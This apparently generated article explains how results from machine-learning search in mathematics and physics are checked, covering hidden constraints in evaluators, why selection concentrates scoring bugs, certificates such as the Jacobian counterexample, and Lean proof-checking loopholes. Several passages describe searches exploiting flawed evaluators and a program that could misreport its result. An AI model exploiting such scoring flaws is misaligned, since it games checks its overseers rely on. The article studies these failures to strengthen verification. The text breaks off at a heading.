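# Validating candidate discoveries from machine-learning search in mathematics and physics

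## How a learned search finds candidates, and why hidden constraints matter

Machine-learning search is a family of methods for finding objects that people can describe but do not know how to construct. Mathematicians use it to look for graphs that refute a conjecture, faster ways to multiply matrices, and formal proofs. Physicists use it to design experiments. These searches all work in much the same way. One program proposes a candidate, meaning an object, proof, design or model that nobody has yet accepted. Another program, the evaluator, scores it, and the search uses the scores to propose better candidates. In physics the evaluator usually contains a simulator, which computes how the modelled system would behave.

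If the evaluator omits a condition that candidates should meet, the highest-scoring candidate may rank first because that condition wasn't checked. Researchers disagree about how to rule this out. Some rely on a certificate, which is data that lets anyone confirm the claim without trusting the search. Others consider whether the search recovers known results, whether a second model or an experiment agrees, or whether an expert understands why the candidate works. Few think a single check is enough for everything.

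### Searching by playing a game

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and perhaps a reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which is a function that assigns each state a probability distribution over the available actions. Training changes the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

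In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, turned the construction of a graph into a game. Building a graph on n vertices takes n(n−1)/2 yes-or-no decisions, one for each pair of vertices. The state consists of the decisions so far and a marker for the pair under consideration. The action is to include or reject that edge. The reward comes only after the last decision, when the evaluator scores the finished graph. With 19 vertices, there are 171 decisions and about 3 × 10^51 ways to make them, too many to try one by one.

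Wagner's worked example is the conjecture that λ₁ + μ ≥ √(n−1) + 1 for every connected graph with n ≥ 3 vertices. A graph is connected if a path of edges links every pair of vertices. λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix (the table of ones and zeros that records which vertices are joined), and μ is the largest number of edges that can be chosen with no two sharing a vertex. A graph whose sum λ₁ + μ falls below the bound refutes the conjecture, so Wagner used the sum as the score and searched for graphs with a low score.

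He used the deep cross-entropy method, in which a neural network holds the policy. In each round the network generates a large batch of graphs, sampling each decision from its current probabilities. The evaluator scores the batch, the program discards all but the best few per cent, and a training step makes the decisions in the surviving graphs slightly more probable. A few of the best graphs also pass unchanged into the next round. After about 5,000 rounds, typically a few hours on an ordinary PC, the search reached a 19-vertex graph with λ₁ = √10 and μ = 2. Its sum is about 5.16, and the conjectured minimum was about 5.24. (Dragan Stevanović had already refuted the conjecture with a graph on 600 vertices, which Wagner learned afterwards.)

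The network has access only to the score, not the conjecture, so the same method can be applied to a different conjecture by changing only the scoring function. The search can also help without finding a counterexample itself. On a conjecture about distances in graphs, Wagner's best 30-vertex candidate scored about 0.4, and a refutation required a score of zero or less. But the top candidates all had the same shape, a long path with a star near its middle, and he enlarged that shape by hand until he had a counterexample on 203 vertices.

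Later researchers have varied the game. *RLGT* (Damnjanović, Milivojević and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for such searches, supports versions in which the agent starts from a complete construction and changes edges one at a time, and versions in which it receives a score after every action. The search for ways to multiply matrices can be set up as a similar game. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system in which the state is a three-dimensional array of numbers encoding the multiplication problem. Each action corresponds to one scalar multiplication, and the reward favours reducing the array to zero in few actions.

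A search can also build an apparatus instead of a graph. In *Active learning machine learns to create new quantum experiments*, Melnikov, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2017) gave an agent a simulated optical table with four light paths. The state is the set of components on the table. Each action adds a beam splitter, mirror, hologram or prism, chosen from 30 combinations of component and position. The simulator then computes the quantum state of the photons, and the agent earns a reward if three of them are entangled in a specified way, described by three numbers, one per photon, such as (3,3,2). The table resets after a reward or after eight components without one.

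Over 50,000 simulated experiments, the agent learned to produce a (3,3,2) state almost every time using four components, the minimum number. When Melnikov and colleagues changed the target to the more complex (3,3,3) state, the agent soon reached it with probability about 0.5, whereas agents without the earlier training made no significant progress. Rewarding designs are rare. In one randomly generated map of 45,605 possible tables, 67 produced a state the researchers counted as interesting.

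### Searching among programs

In evolutionary program search, by contrast, the candidates are computer programs that construct the object, and a language model proposes them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, are the best-known systems. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes the approach as a search for objects that have a short description as a Python program. The space of programs is hard to search because there is no obvious sense in which two programs are close together. A language model provides a sense of closeness because it can read several programs and write similar ones.

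Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve's cycle in *ThetaEvolve*. A database stores earlier programs and their scores. The system puts a few of these in a prompt with a description of the problem and asks a language model for edits that might improve one. It runs the edited program, an evaluator scores the output, and the new program joins the database. Programs with higher scores are more likely to be used in later prompts, although the database also keeps some programs for variety. AlphaEvolve does not change the language model's weights, so all the progress accumulates in the database. Wang and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the cycle to update the weights as well, and found that this beat the version without training on the four open problems they compared.

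Both approaches follow the same formula, which *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes as p* = arg max V(p). The search returns the candidate p that the evaluator V scores highest. V is the only part of the search that represents what the researcher wants, so Wang and colleagues list an "unhackable evaluator" among the things people must prepare by hand before a run.

Small choices in V can matter. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's evaluator forbids any overlap, while the open-source version they built on allows overlaps of up to a millionth, which makes the problem slightly different. Their best sum is 2.6359857 with the tolerance and 2.63598308 under the strict rule, and the previous best they list is 2.63598283. The tolerance increased their sum by about ten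 times the margin of the record. They had to shrink their circles slightly to claim the record under the strict rule.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a candidate satisfies the rules as written, while validation means checking that it also answers the intended question or holds in the physical world. Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe learning systems that satisfy "the letter of the task" without solving it as desired.

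The conjecture in Wagner's example covers only connected graphs. Suppose a programmer forgot that condition and wrote an evaluator that computed λ₁ + μ for any graph on 19 vertices. The graph with no edges has λ₁ = 0 and μ = 0, so its sum is 0, well below that of the real counterexample. It would pass verification because it has 19 vertices and a sum below 5.24, but it would have no bearing on the conjecture because it isn't connected.

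Damnjanović and colleagues guard against this by writing the condition into the score. In their replication of earlier disproofs, they give −10 to any disconnected graph. For another conjecture, about graph energy (the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues), they give −2000 to any graph that is disconnected or has a vertex with six or more edges. That conjecture also exempts the closed loops on 3, 5 and 7 vertices, but their scoring function does not test for those. The omission is harmless at 14 vertices, where they ran the search. At 7 vertices, the same function would give the loop a positive score, because its energy of about 8.99 exceeds the bound of about 8.49, and the loop could be mistaken for a counterexample even though the conjecture excludes it.

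Verifying an apparatus means showing that the simulated table produces the target state, while validating it requires either building a real table that does so or giving an argument that one would.

### Hidden constraints

Engineers who optimise designs by simulation have a name for conditions like the missing word "connected". Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, classify constraints by four questions:

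- Can anyone measure how far a candidate is from meeting or breaking the constraint, or only whether it does?
- Does the simulation still give meaningful output when a candidate breaks it?
- Can anyone test it without running the simulation?
- Does the problem as given to the solver (the search program) state it?

A hidden constraint is one that the problem does not state. Le Digabel and Wild classify constraints with four yes-or-no questions, which would allow sixteen classes, but they count nine because all hidden constraints fall into a single class. Since nobody has specified the boundary of a hidden constraint, nobody can measure the distance to it or test for it in advance, and output from beyond it should not be trusted.

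Their example is minimising f(log x) over real x, where f is some simulation. Here log x is defined only for positive x. If the problem statement includes x > 0, this is an ordinary constraint that the solver can respect from the start. Otherwise the constraint is hidden, and the solver runs into it only by trying zero or a negative number. A hidden constraint is not necessarily a bug, because the simulator's author may well have known about the condition and put a test for it in the code without the solver having that information.

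The effect of a violation depends on how the program responds. Often it crashes. In *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Black-Box Simulation-Based Optimization*, Le Digabel and Wild (2016) cite a simulator of styrene production that stops early on 60% of inputs drawn uniformly from its permitted range, without indicating why. Crashes waste computing time and can make a region hard to search, but a crashed candidate cannot be chosen as the best because it has no score. The usual remedy is to assign a penalty score. Wang and colleagues, for instance, give −0.2 to a program that yields no solution because it crashes or runs out of time, and −0.1 to one whose solution fails a validity check, such as the one for overlapping circles.

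A violation can also pass unnoticed, as Le Digabel and Wild mention briefly, and this is more serious for anyone who wants to trust the search's best result. Suppose the program computing f(log x) uses complex numbers and keeps only the real part of the logarithm. The logarithm of −1 is iπ, whose real part is 0, the same as the logarithm of 1. The program therefore returns an ordinary value at x = −1, and the search will offer −1 as readily as 1. The earliest published use of the term "hidden constraint" that Le Digabel and Wild know of, from 1967, concerned a case of this sort. After computing the performance of a condenser design, the engineers had to confirm that its Reynolds number, which indicates how turbulent a flow is, was high enough to justify the equations they had used, because the equations give an answer even when it is too low.

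In the condenser case, a programmer can add the missing test because the design determines the Reynolds number. This isn't possible for physics the simulator leaves out, because the program contains no quantity to test. The taxonomy defines hidden constraints by what information the solver has, and for scientific search that definition must be extended to conditions that appear nowhere in the code. Melnikov and colleagues, for example, omit the weaker components of the light their crystals emit because their amplitudes are much smaller than those of the components they keep. Their simulator also doesn't model misalignment or instability, which build up as an experiment gets longer, so they limit the number of optical elements instead. Both choices are reasonable, but a design that depended on the omitted light, or was unusually sensitive to misalignment, would receive the same score as a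 robust one.

### Why selection concentrates errors

Even rare or small errors in an evaluator often matter when choosing the winner of a large search. An error in a candidate's favour raises its score, so the winner is more likely to have benefited from one than a candidate picked at random.

In the mild case, every score is slightly off. Suppose each score is a candidate's true value plus an error. True values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and all of these are independent, both within a candidate and between candidates. The variance of the scores is then 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, of which error contributes 0.25, or a fifth. Because the variables are normal, a candidate that scores s has an expected true value of 0.8s and an expected error of 0.2s. The same split applies to the winner, because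 the search picks it by score alone. Among a million candidates, the top score averages about 5.44, made up of 4.35 of true value and 1.09 of error, whereas the error of a random candidate averages zero.

The winner's score is inflated, but the winner is still very good, and a researcher who knew the two standard deviations could discount the score accordingly. However, this example assumes normally distributed errors, which makes large errors extremely rare. Mistakes in code tend to have no effect on almost all inputs and a huge effect on a few.

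Suppose instead that scores are exact except for a bug, which adds 10 to the score of 1 candidate in 100,000. True values again have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the bug occurs regardless of true value, and candidates are independent. Before the search, a researcher tests the evaluator on 1,000 random candidates. The chance that at least one triggers the bug is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%. She would need to test about 300,000 candidates for a 95% chance of triggering it.

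Now the search runs through a million candidates. On average ten of them trigger the bug, and the chance that none does is about e^−10, or 1 in 22,000. The best candidate that doesn't trigger the bug scores about 4.9, while those that do score around 10, so the search almost surely returns one that does. That candidate will score about 11.5, but its true value will be about 1.5. The search also finds a candidate with a true value of 4.9 but ranks it below all ten or so that trigger the bug.

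A search of a million candidates is realistic. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that FunSearch used 2,000,000 programs for a single instance of one combinatorial problem, at a cost of $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing. The paper's own method, in which a language-model agent states a hypothesis before each change, needed 2,100 calls to the model on the problem it tackled. If each call produced one independent candidate, the search would have about a 2% chance of hitting the bug. Smaller searches are less likely to hit it, but only because they explore less.

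The size of the bug matters as much as its frequency. If it added 1 to a score instead of 10, the best affected candidate would score around 2.5, and a correctly scored candidate would nearly always win. The two kinds are equally likely to win when the bug adds a little more than 3.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, since a learned search proposes candidates that resemble its earlier successes. This can make the search either less or more likely to produce candidates that exploit a bug. A million similar candidates cover fewer possibilities than a million independent ones, so a bug that affects only unusual candidates may never come up. But once the cross-entropy method generates a single graph whose score is inflated by a bug, that graph ranks in the top few per cent, and the next training step makes similar graphs more probable. Errors that raise the score gradually are worse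 still, because the search can progress from small errors to large ones. In circle packing, for example, the tolerance allows slightly larger radii with slightly more overlap.

Rechecking the winner is therefore far more informative than testing the evaluator on a random sample, provided that the recheck does not repeat the fault. Damnjanović and colleagues publish a separate script, written for a different mathematical software system, that tests their counterexamples after the search. *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark for searches in combinatorial geometry, recomputes the relevant properties of every configuration the evolving programs return, using an evaluator they cannot alter. This stops a program from misreporting its result, but it would not catch an error in the evaluator's geometry code.

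## The view that a checkable certificate is enough

Rechecking a search's best candidate is most convincing when the recheck doesn't rely on anything from the search. Gukov, Halverson and Ruehle (2024), in *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture*, rest much of their case for machine learning in pure mathematics on this. They concede that the methods are often random, error-prone and hard to interpret. But a researcher can design a game that an agent wins by finding a sequence of permitted steps from one mathematical object to another. That sequence is a certificate because anyone can check each step. Poor training may slow the agent or prevent it from finding a sequence, but it doesn't affect whether a given sequence is valid.

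They don't claim that machine learning always yields a certificate, and they describe a second route in which a trained network only suggests a conjecture. One network learned to predict a knot's signature (a whole number computed from the knot) from twelve other quantities, and an analysis of the network singled out three of them. The network's accuracy was only a hint that the signature was related to these quantities. Experts turned the hint into a conjecture, revised it when counterexamples turned up, and supplied the rigour by proving it.

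Their simplest example of a game is recognising the unknot. A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and a knot diagram is a flat drawing of it that shows which strand passes over which at each crossing. Any diagram of a knot can be turned into any other diagram of the same knot using three kinds of local change, called Reidemeister moves: adding or removing a twist in a strand, sliding one strand across another, and sliding a strand past a crossing. If some sequence of these moves turns a tangled diagram into a plain circle, the loop is the unknot. An agent may need many attempts to find such a sequence, but a person can then check it with pencil and paper.

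### Ribbon knots

*Searching for Ribbons with Machine Learning* (Gukov, Halverson and colleagues, 2023) reports new results from a harder game of the same kind. The game adds a fourth move, attaching a band, which cuts the loop in two places and reconnects the loose ends along the two edges of a thin strip. A knot is ribbon if, for some number k, attaching k − 1 bands and making any number of Reidemeister moves turns it into k circles that are neither knotted nor linked. The trefoil, the simplest true knot, is not ribbon, but the square knot is, because one band is enough to turn it into two such circles.

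Running the moves backwards shows that the knot is the edge of a disk. Each of the k circles is the edge of its own disk, and the k − 1 bands join these disks into one. In three dimensions this single disk may pass through itself, but only in a mild way, and the overlapping parts can be pulled apart in a fourth dimension. A knot that is the edge of a smooth disk in four dimensions is called slice, so every ribbon knot is slice.

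In the game that Gukov and colleagues programmed, the state is the current diagram and the position of any unfinished band. The agent can start a band, pass it over or under the next strand, twist it, or attach its end. Each time the agent attaches a band, a topology program called SnapPy chooses Reidemeister moves to simplify the new diagram, and the agent wins if only unlinked circles remain. The bands and the simplifying moves together form the certificate.

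The most successful player, a random walker, learned very little. It picks among the legal moves using fixed weights, which the team tuned by Bayesian optimisation, a way of choosing settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. The tuned walker gives each way of attaching a band a weight of 17, against 3 for a twist and 1 for going over or under a strand. On the knots that the team generated for testing, it beat the neural networks they had trained by reinforcement learning. If a certificate is enough, how little the walker learned has no bearing on the results, because a sequence of moves found by a weighted random walk is as good a proof as any other.

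The walker's main result concerns the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. One way to refute it would be to find two knots with the same 0-surgery, one of them slice and the other not. (The 0-surgery is a three-dimensional space made by removing a tube around the knot and gluing a solid tube back in differently.) Ciprian Manolescu, a member of the team, and Lisa Piccirillo had earlier studied a family of 3,375 pairs with matching 0-surgeries. Known invariants show that neither knot is slice in 2,522 of these pairs. The walker found that both knots were ribbon in 843 of the remaining 853. Ribbon knots are slice, so those 843 pairs cannot provide the mismatch needed for a counterexample.

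The 843 exclusions are theorems, but they do little to support the conjecture, since there are infinitely many other places to look for a counterexample.

### What a failed search shows

If the walker finds no bands for a knot, the knot may still be ribbon. In five of the other ten pairs, the programs showed that one knot was ribbon but failed to show this for its partner. All five partners turned out to be ribbon too. An exhaustive search with a different program found three bands for one of them, and an indirect argument suggested by Piccirillo showed that the other four were ribbon without producing any bands.

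Gukov and colleagues also ran the walker on alternating knots (whose strands go over and under in turn) with up to 20 crossings, using only knots for which other researchers had already found ribbon disks. With five minutes per knot, it succeeded on about 90% of them, and on about 84% of those with 20 crossings. It may have missed the rest, which are also ribbon, because it ran out of time or because the program cannot represent a band that crosses itself. The mathematics allows such bands, but the program can imitate one only by working with a larger diagram.

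Proving that a knot is not ribbon requires a different certificate. Every slice knot has signature zero, for example, so a nonzero signature proves that a knot is neither slice nor ribbon. For the ten knots in the last five pairs, the team had neither a set of bands nor an obstruction. No known algorithm decides whether a knot is ribbon. Certifying whether a knot is the unknot is easier, because a short certificate exists for either answer.

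### Confirming a graph counterexample

A reader can confirm Wagner's 19-vertex counterexample to λ₁ + μ ≥ √(n−1) + 1 without knowing anything about the search. A graph with the same values, λ₁ = √10 and μ = 2, has two hubs, each joined to eight leaves of its own and to one shared middle vertex. This graph is connected and has 2 + 16 + 1 = 19 vertices.

Every edge touches a hub, so at most two edges can avoid sharing a vertex. One edge from each hub to a leaf achieves this, so μ = 2. For λ₁, assign a weight of 1 to each leaf, 2 to the middle vertex and √10 to each hub. At every vertex, the neighbours' weights then add up to √10 times the vertex's own weight:

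- A leaf has one neighbour, a hub, which gives √10.
- The middle vertex has two hubs as neighbours, which gives 2√10.
- A hub has eight leaves and the middle vertex as neighbours, which gives 8 + 2 = 10 = √10 × √10.

This makes √10 an eigenvalue. All the weights are positive and the graph is connected, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem it is the largest eigenvalue.

It remains to show that √10 + 2 < √18 + 1, or equivalently √10 + 1 < √18. Both sides are positive, so squaring them gives the equivalent inequality 11 + 2√10 < 18, or 2√10 < 7. Squaring again gives 40 < 49, which is true, so the conjecture is false.

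Wagner's other counterexamples need other checks. He refuted a conjecture about the permanents of matrices of zeros and ones. A permanent is a sum of products of entries, so here it is a whole number that a computer can find exactly. The 203-vertex graph he built by hand is harder to check because its score depends on an eigenvalue of a 203-by-203 matrix of distances. In practice, a computer can only approximate such an eigenvalue, so the check must also bound the error.

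### A certificate that holds only modulo 2

A certificate also proves a result only within a particular domain, as AlphaTensor's best-known result shows. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the usual rule takes 64 multiplications of entries. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications, and applying it at two levels multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. In 2022 AlphaTensor found a method with 47 that works in arithmetic modulo 2.

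The certificate is a list of 47 products, with instructions for adding them up to get the answer. Each product multiplies a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination of entries from the second. To check the certificate, a program expands these expressions and compares the result with the true matrix product. A computer can compare all 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients almost instantly.

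AlphaTensor's method passes this test in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, but it fails in ordinary arithmetic. As a smaller example, computing a² + b² normally takes two multiplications, but modulo 2 it takes only one, because (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² and 2ab is always 0. With ordinary integers, this shortcut gives 4 instead of 2 when a = b = 1. Similarly, a coefficient of 2 where the true product has 0 is correct modulo 2 but wrong for integers.

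The 47-multiplication method doesn't work on matrices of real numbers. AlphaTensor's best method for those needed 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication method that uses complex numbers, so its certificate has to be checked in complex arithmetic.

### Spheres around a sphere

The kissing number of a space is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In the plane it is six, as anyone can confirm with seven identical coins. Two spheres that touch the central one don't overlap if the directions to their centres are at least 60° apart. A list of directions in which every pair is at least 60° apart therefore proves that the kissing number is at least the length of the list.

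In four dimensions, there are 24 vectors with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and two equal to 0, such as (1, 0, −1, 0), because there are six ways to place the nonzero entries and four ways to choose their signs. These vectors form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. Each vector has length √2, so the inner product of two of them is 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The angle is at least 60° exactly when the inner product is at most 1.

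The pairs can be sorted by how many nonzero positions the two vectors share:

- Two vectors share both positions in 36 pairs. They differ in one sign or in both, so the inner product is 0 or −2.
- They share no position in 48 pairs, and the inner product is 0.
- They share one position in 192 pairs, and the inner product is 1 or −1.

These add up to 276, and no inner product exceeds 1, so 24 spheres fit. The list can't show that a 25th would not fit. Oleg Musin proved that separately, with a much longer argument.

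AlphaEvolve's result in eleven dimensions is a certificate of the same type. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to fit 593 spheres, one more than the previous best. There are 175,528 pairs to check, and the arrangement lacks the symmetry that shortened the check in four dimensions. DeepMind published the arrangement as 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The points lie at slightly different distances from the origin, so the test is instead that no two points may be closer to each other than the farthest point is to the origin.

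To see why this is enough, take two of the points, x and y, with x at least as far from the origin as y. By the test, |x − y|² ≥ |x|². Expanding the left side gives |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y, so 2x·y ≤ |y|², which is at most |x||y|. The cosine of the angle between x and y is x·y / (|x||y|), so it is at most 1/2 and the angle is at least 60°. Scaling every point to the same distance from the origin leaves the angles unchanged and gives the centres of 593 spheres. The program can compare squared distances instead of distances, so it handles only whole numbers. It needs about 1.9 million squarings for the pairs, which is very little work for a computer.

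### Exact and interval arithmetic

DeepMind used whole numbers because computers normally work in floating point, which keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a programmer rescales the 24 four-dimensional vectors to length 1. The nonzero entries become ±1/√2, and the limit on the inner product becomes 1/2. The inner product is exactly 1/2 in 96 of the 276 pairs, but a computer has to round 1/√2, and the square comes out as 0.4999999999999999 or 0.5000000000000001, depending on the rounding. In the second case the program rejects a valid arrangement. A tolerance would prevent this, but the program would then also accept some arrangements with tiny overlaps, as in circle packing.

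Exact arithmetic avoids the problem by never rounding. The program stores whole numbers in full and fractions as pairs of whole numbers. Square roots need more care, but squaring often removes them, as it did in reducing Wagner's inequality to 40 < 49. The main drawback is that the numbers can become very long in a big calculation.

In interval arithmetic, the program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. After each operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them. For Wagner's graph, √10 lies between 3.16 and 3.17, and √18 lies between 4.24 and 4.25. Therefore λ₁ + μ is at most 5.17, and the conjectured minimum is at least 5.24. Even these crude bounds prove that the sum is below the conjectured minimum as rigorously as the exact calculation does. The same method works for the 203-vertex graph if its eigenvalue isn't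 too close to the critical value.

Interval arithmetic can't confirm that a constraint holds when the value exactly equals the limit. If an inner product is exactly 1/2, its rounded bounds will usually run from just below 1/2 to just above it, however many digits the program keeps. A researcher can use exact arithmetic instead or, as Wang and colleagues did with their circles, accept a slightly lower score to create a gap.

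### The Jacobian counterexample

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Monash Lens used his casual post on X as a headline, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date the announcement to 20 July. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the example.

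The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take n complex numbers to n complex numbers, with each output a polynomial in the inputs. A map's Jacobian matrix contains the partial derivative of every output with respect to every input. Wherever the determinant of this matrix is nonzero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be inverted locally. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse.

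Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, so the Jacobian conjecture is false.

Anyone can check the collision with fractions. At the first point x and y are 0, so f₁ = z = −1/4 and the other two outputs are 0. At the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The outputs are:

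- f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. This leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of f₂ and f₃, which were 0 anyway.

The determinant takes longer to check because the claim covers every point. The usual method is to write out the nine partial derivatives, expand the determinant as a polynomial and check that everything except −2 cancels. The three outputs have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so the determinant could have degree as high as 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has up to 680 coefficients, and all of them except the constant term must vanish. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao calls the verification "extremely quick" but adds that the cancellation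 looks like "a massive miracle" in this form.

Several people confirmed the result within days. Ramos and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. They defined polynomials and their derivatives from scratch, proved that these derivatives match the ordinary ones from calculus, and derived the determinant, the collision and the absence of a polynomial inverse. They note that proofs in Lean, another such program, had appeared on the day of the announcement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that the Lean check was complete by the time he woke up the next morning.

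Other mathematicians soon built on the example. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) uses Alpöge's map to refute a related conjecture, and notes that a reader can check both refutations by hand, even though AI found the map. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructs further examples and verifies the identities in exact rational arithmetic.

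This certificate also has a limited scope. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every dimension above three, but there is no corresponding way to remove a coordinate and reach dimension two. Gao points out that the two-dimensional conjecture remains open and that an earlier result had confirmed it for polynomials of degree up to 100.

### What the Lean kernel guarantees

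Many results depend on an argument that is much too long to check like this. If someone has formalised the argument, by writing the statement and proof in a language that a computer can check, then the argument itself can be the certificate. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, on his Xena Project blog, Buzzard recalls turning to Lean nine years ago because he no longer trusted many mathematicians on technical details. When he heard about a different counterexample found by AI, in May 2026, his first question was whether it had a Lean formalisation.

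In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term, or piece of data, of that type. The kernel is a small program that checks whether the term has the claimed type, using only fixed rules and the axioms in force. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bugs, the formal statement follows from those axioms. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant.

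The kernel applies the same rules to a proof from an expert, a language model or a random search. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) describes a project that relies on this. An unverified generator writes entries for a database of results about codes. Each entry includes the steps of its derivation and counts as a theorem only once Lean has accepted those steps.

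The words "checked in Lean" can still describe something weaker. A file may contain the placeholder `sorry`, which lets an author leave a proof unfinished, or it may assume the hard part of the proof as an extra axiom. An author may also use the command `native_decide` to speed up a long calculation. The kernel can replay a calculation step by step, but `native_decide` compiles it to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer without that check. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) forbids the command throughout, because relying on it means trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel.

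*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a case in which Lean's ordinary evaluation of a piece of text gave an empty string while the compiled code returned the entire original text. Combining the two results gives a proof that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the firm could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory-safety fault within about three hours of the report and the remaining mismatch within five days. The contradiction required native evaluation, so proofs that rely on the kernel alone were not affected.

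A reader can test for all of these shortcuts automatically. *A Kernel-Checked Exclusion Certificate for Erdős Problem 647* (2026) includes an audit file that checks which axioms each of the project's 579 theorems depends on. The file fails to compile if any theorem uses an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones, leaves a sorry in place or relies on compiled code.

The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written other checkers that read the same proofs. Lean's *Test "perf/refute-cheap-last"* gives checkers a false declaration designed to require a lot of computation to refute. The official checker rejected it in 176 milliseconds, and separate checkers such as nanoda and lean4lean also rejected it.

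Formal proof can also establish that something does not exist, which the ribbon search could not do. A number is powerful if the square of every prime that divides it also divides it, and the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture says that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* first shows that such a triple would have to begin with an odd number n, so n and n + 2 would both be odd and powerful. It then divides the range into chunks, lists every such pair in each, and formally proves that the lists are complete. They contain only seven pairs. The smallest is 25 = 5² and 27 = 3³, but 26 = 2 × 13 is not powerful, and neither is the middle number in the other six cases.

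## The view that a search earns trust by recovering known results

Many claims that come out of a search have no short certificate. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres, for instance, doesn't show how close 593 is to the maximum, and a formula that fits a few small cases may fail at the next one. In these cases, researchers often test the tool instead, by running the search and its evaluator on a problem whose answer is established. If the search recovers that answer, the problem statement, the evaluator and the search have worked together at least once, which is some reason to trust them on a new problem.

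Researchers who rely on such tests mostly treat them as a first step. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, including some solved inequalities used only as benchmarks. One unsolved problem is to find the smallest set of points, with coordinates taken modulo a prime p, that contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a general construction, and Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google DeepMind, derived a formula for its size. The team compared such formulas with the sizes they had already computed for several primes. A match gave them "some confidence", and when they wanted certainty, they had another system, AlphaProof, write a proof in Lean. In four dimensions, they had no exact formula to compare and AlphaProof could not handle the proof, so they checked the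 proof by hand.

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, similarly treat a numerical match as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems, most of them unsolved, with some solved ones for calibration. Other problems require an exact expression for a constant that mathematicians can so far only compute numerically. A program accepts an expression if it matches the computed value to 20 digits, or to as many as are reliable.

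### Four kinds of known-case test

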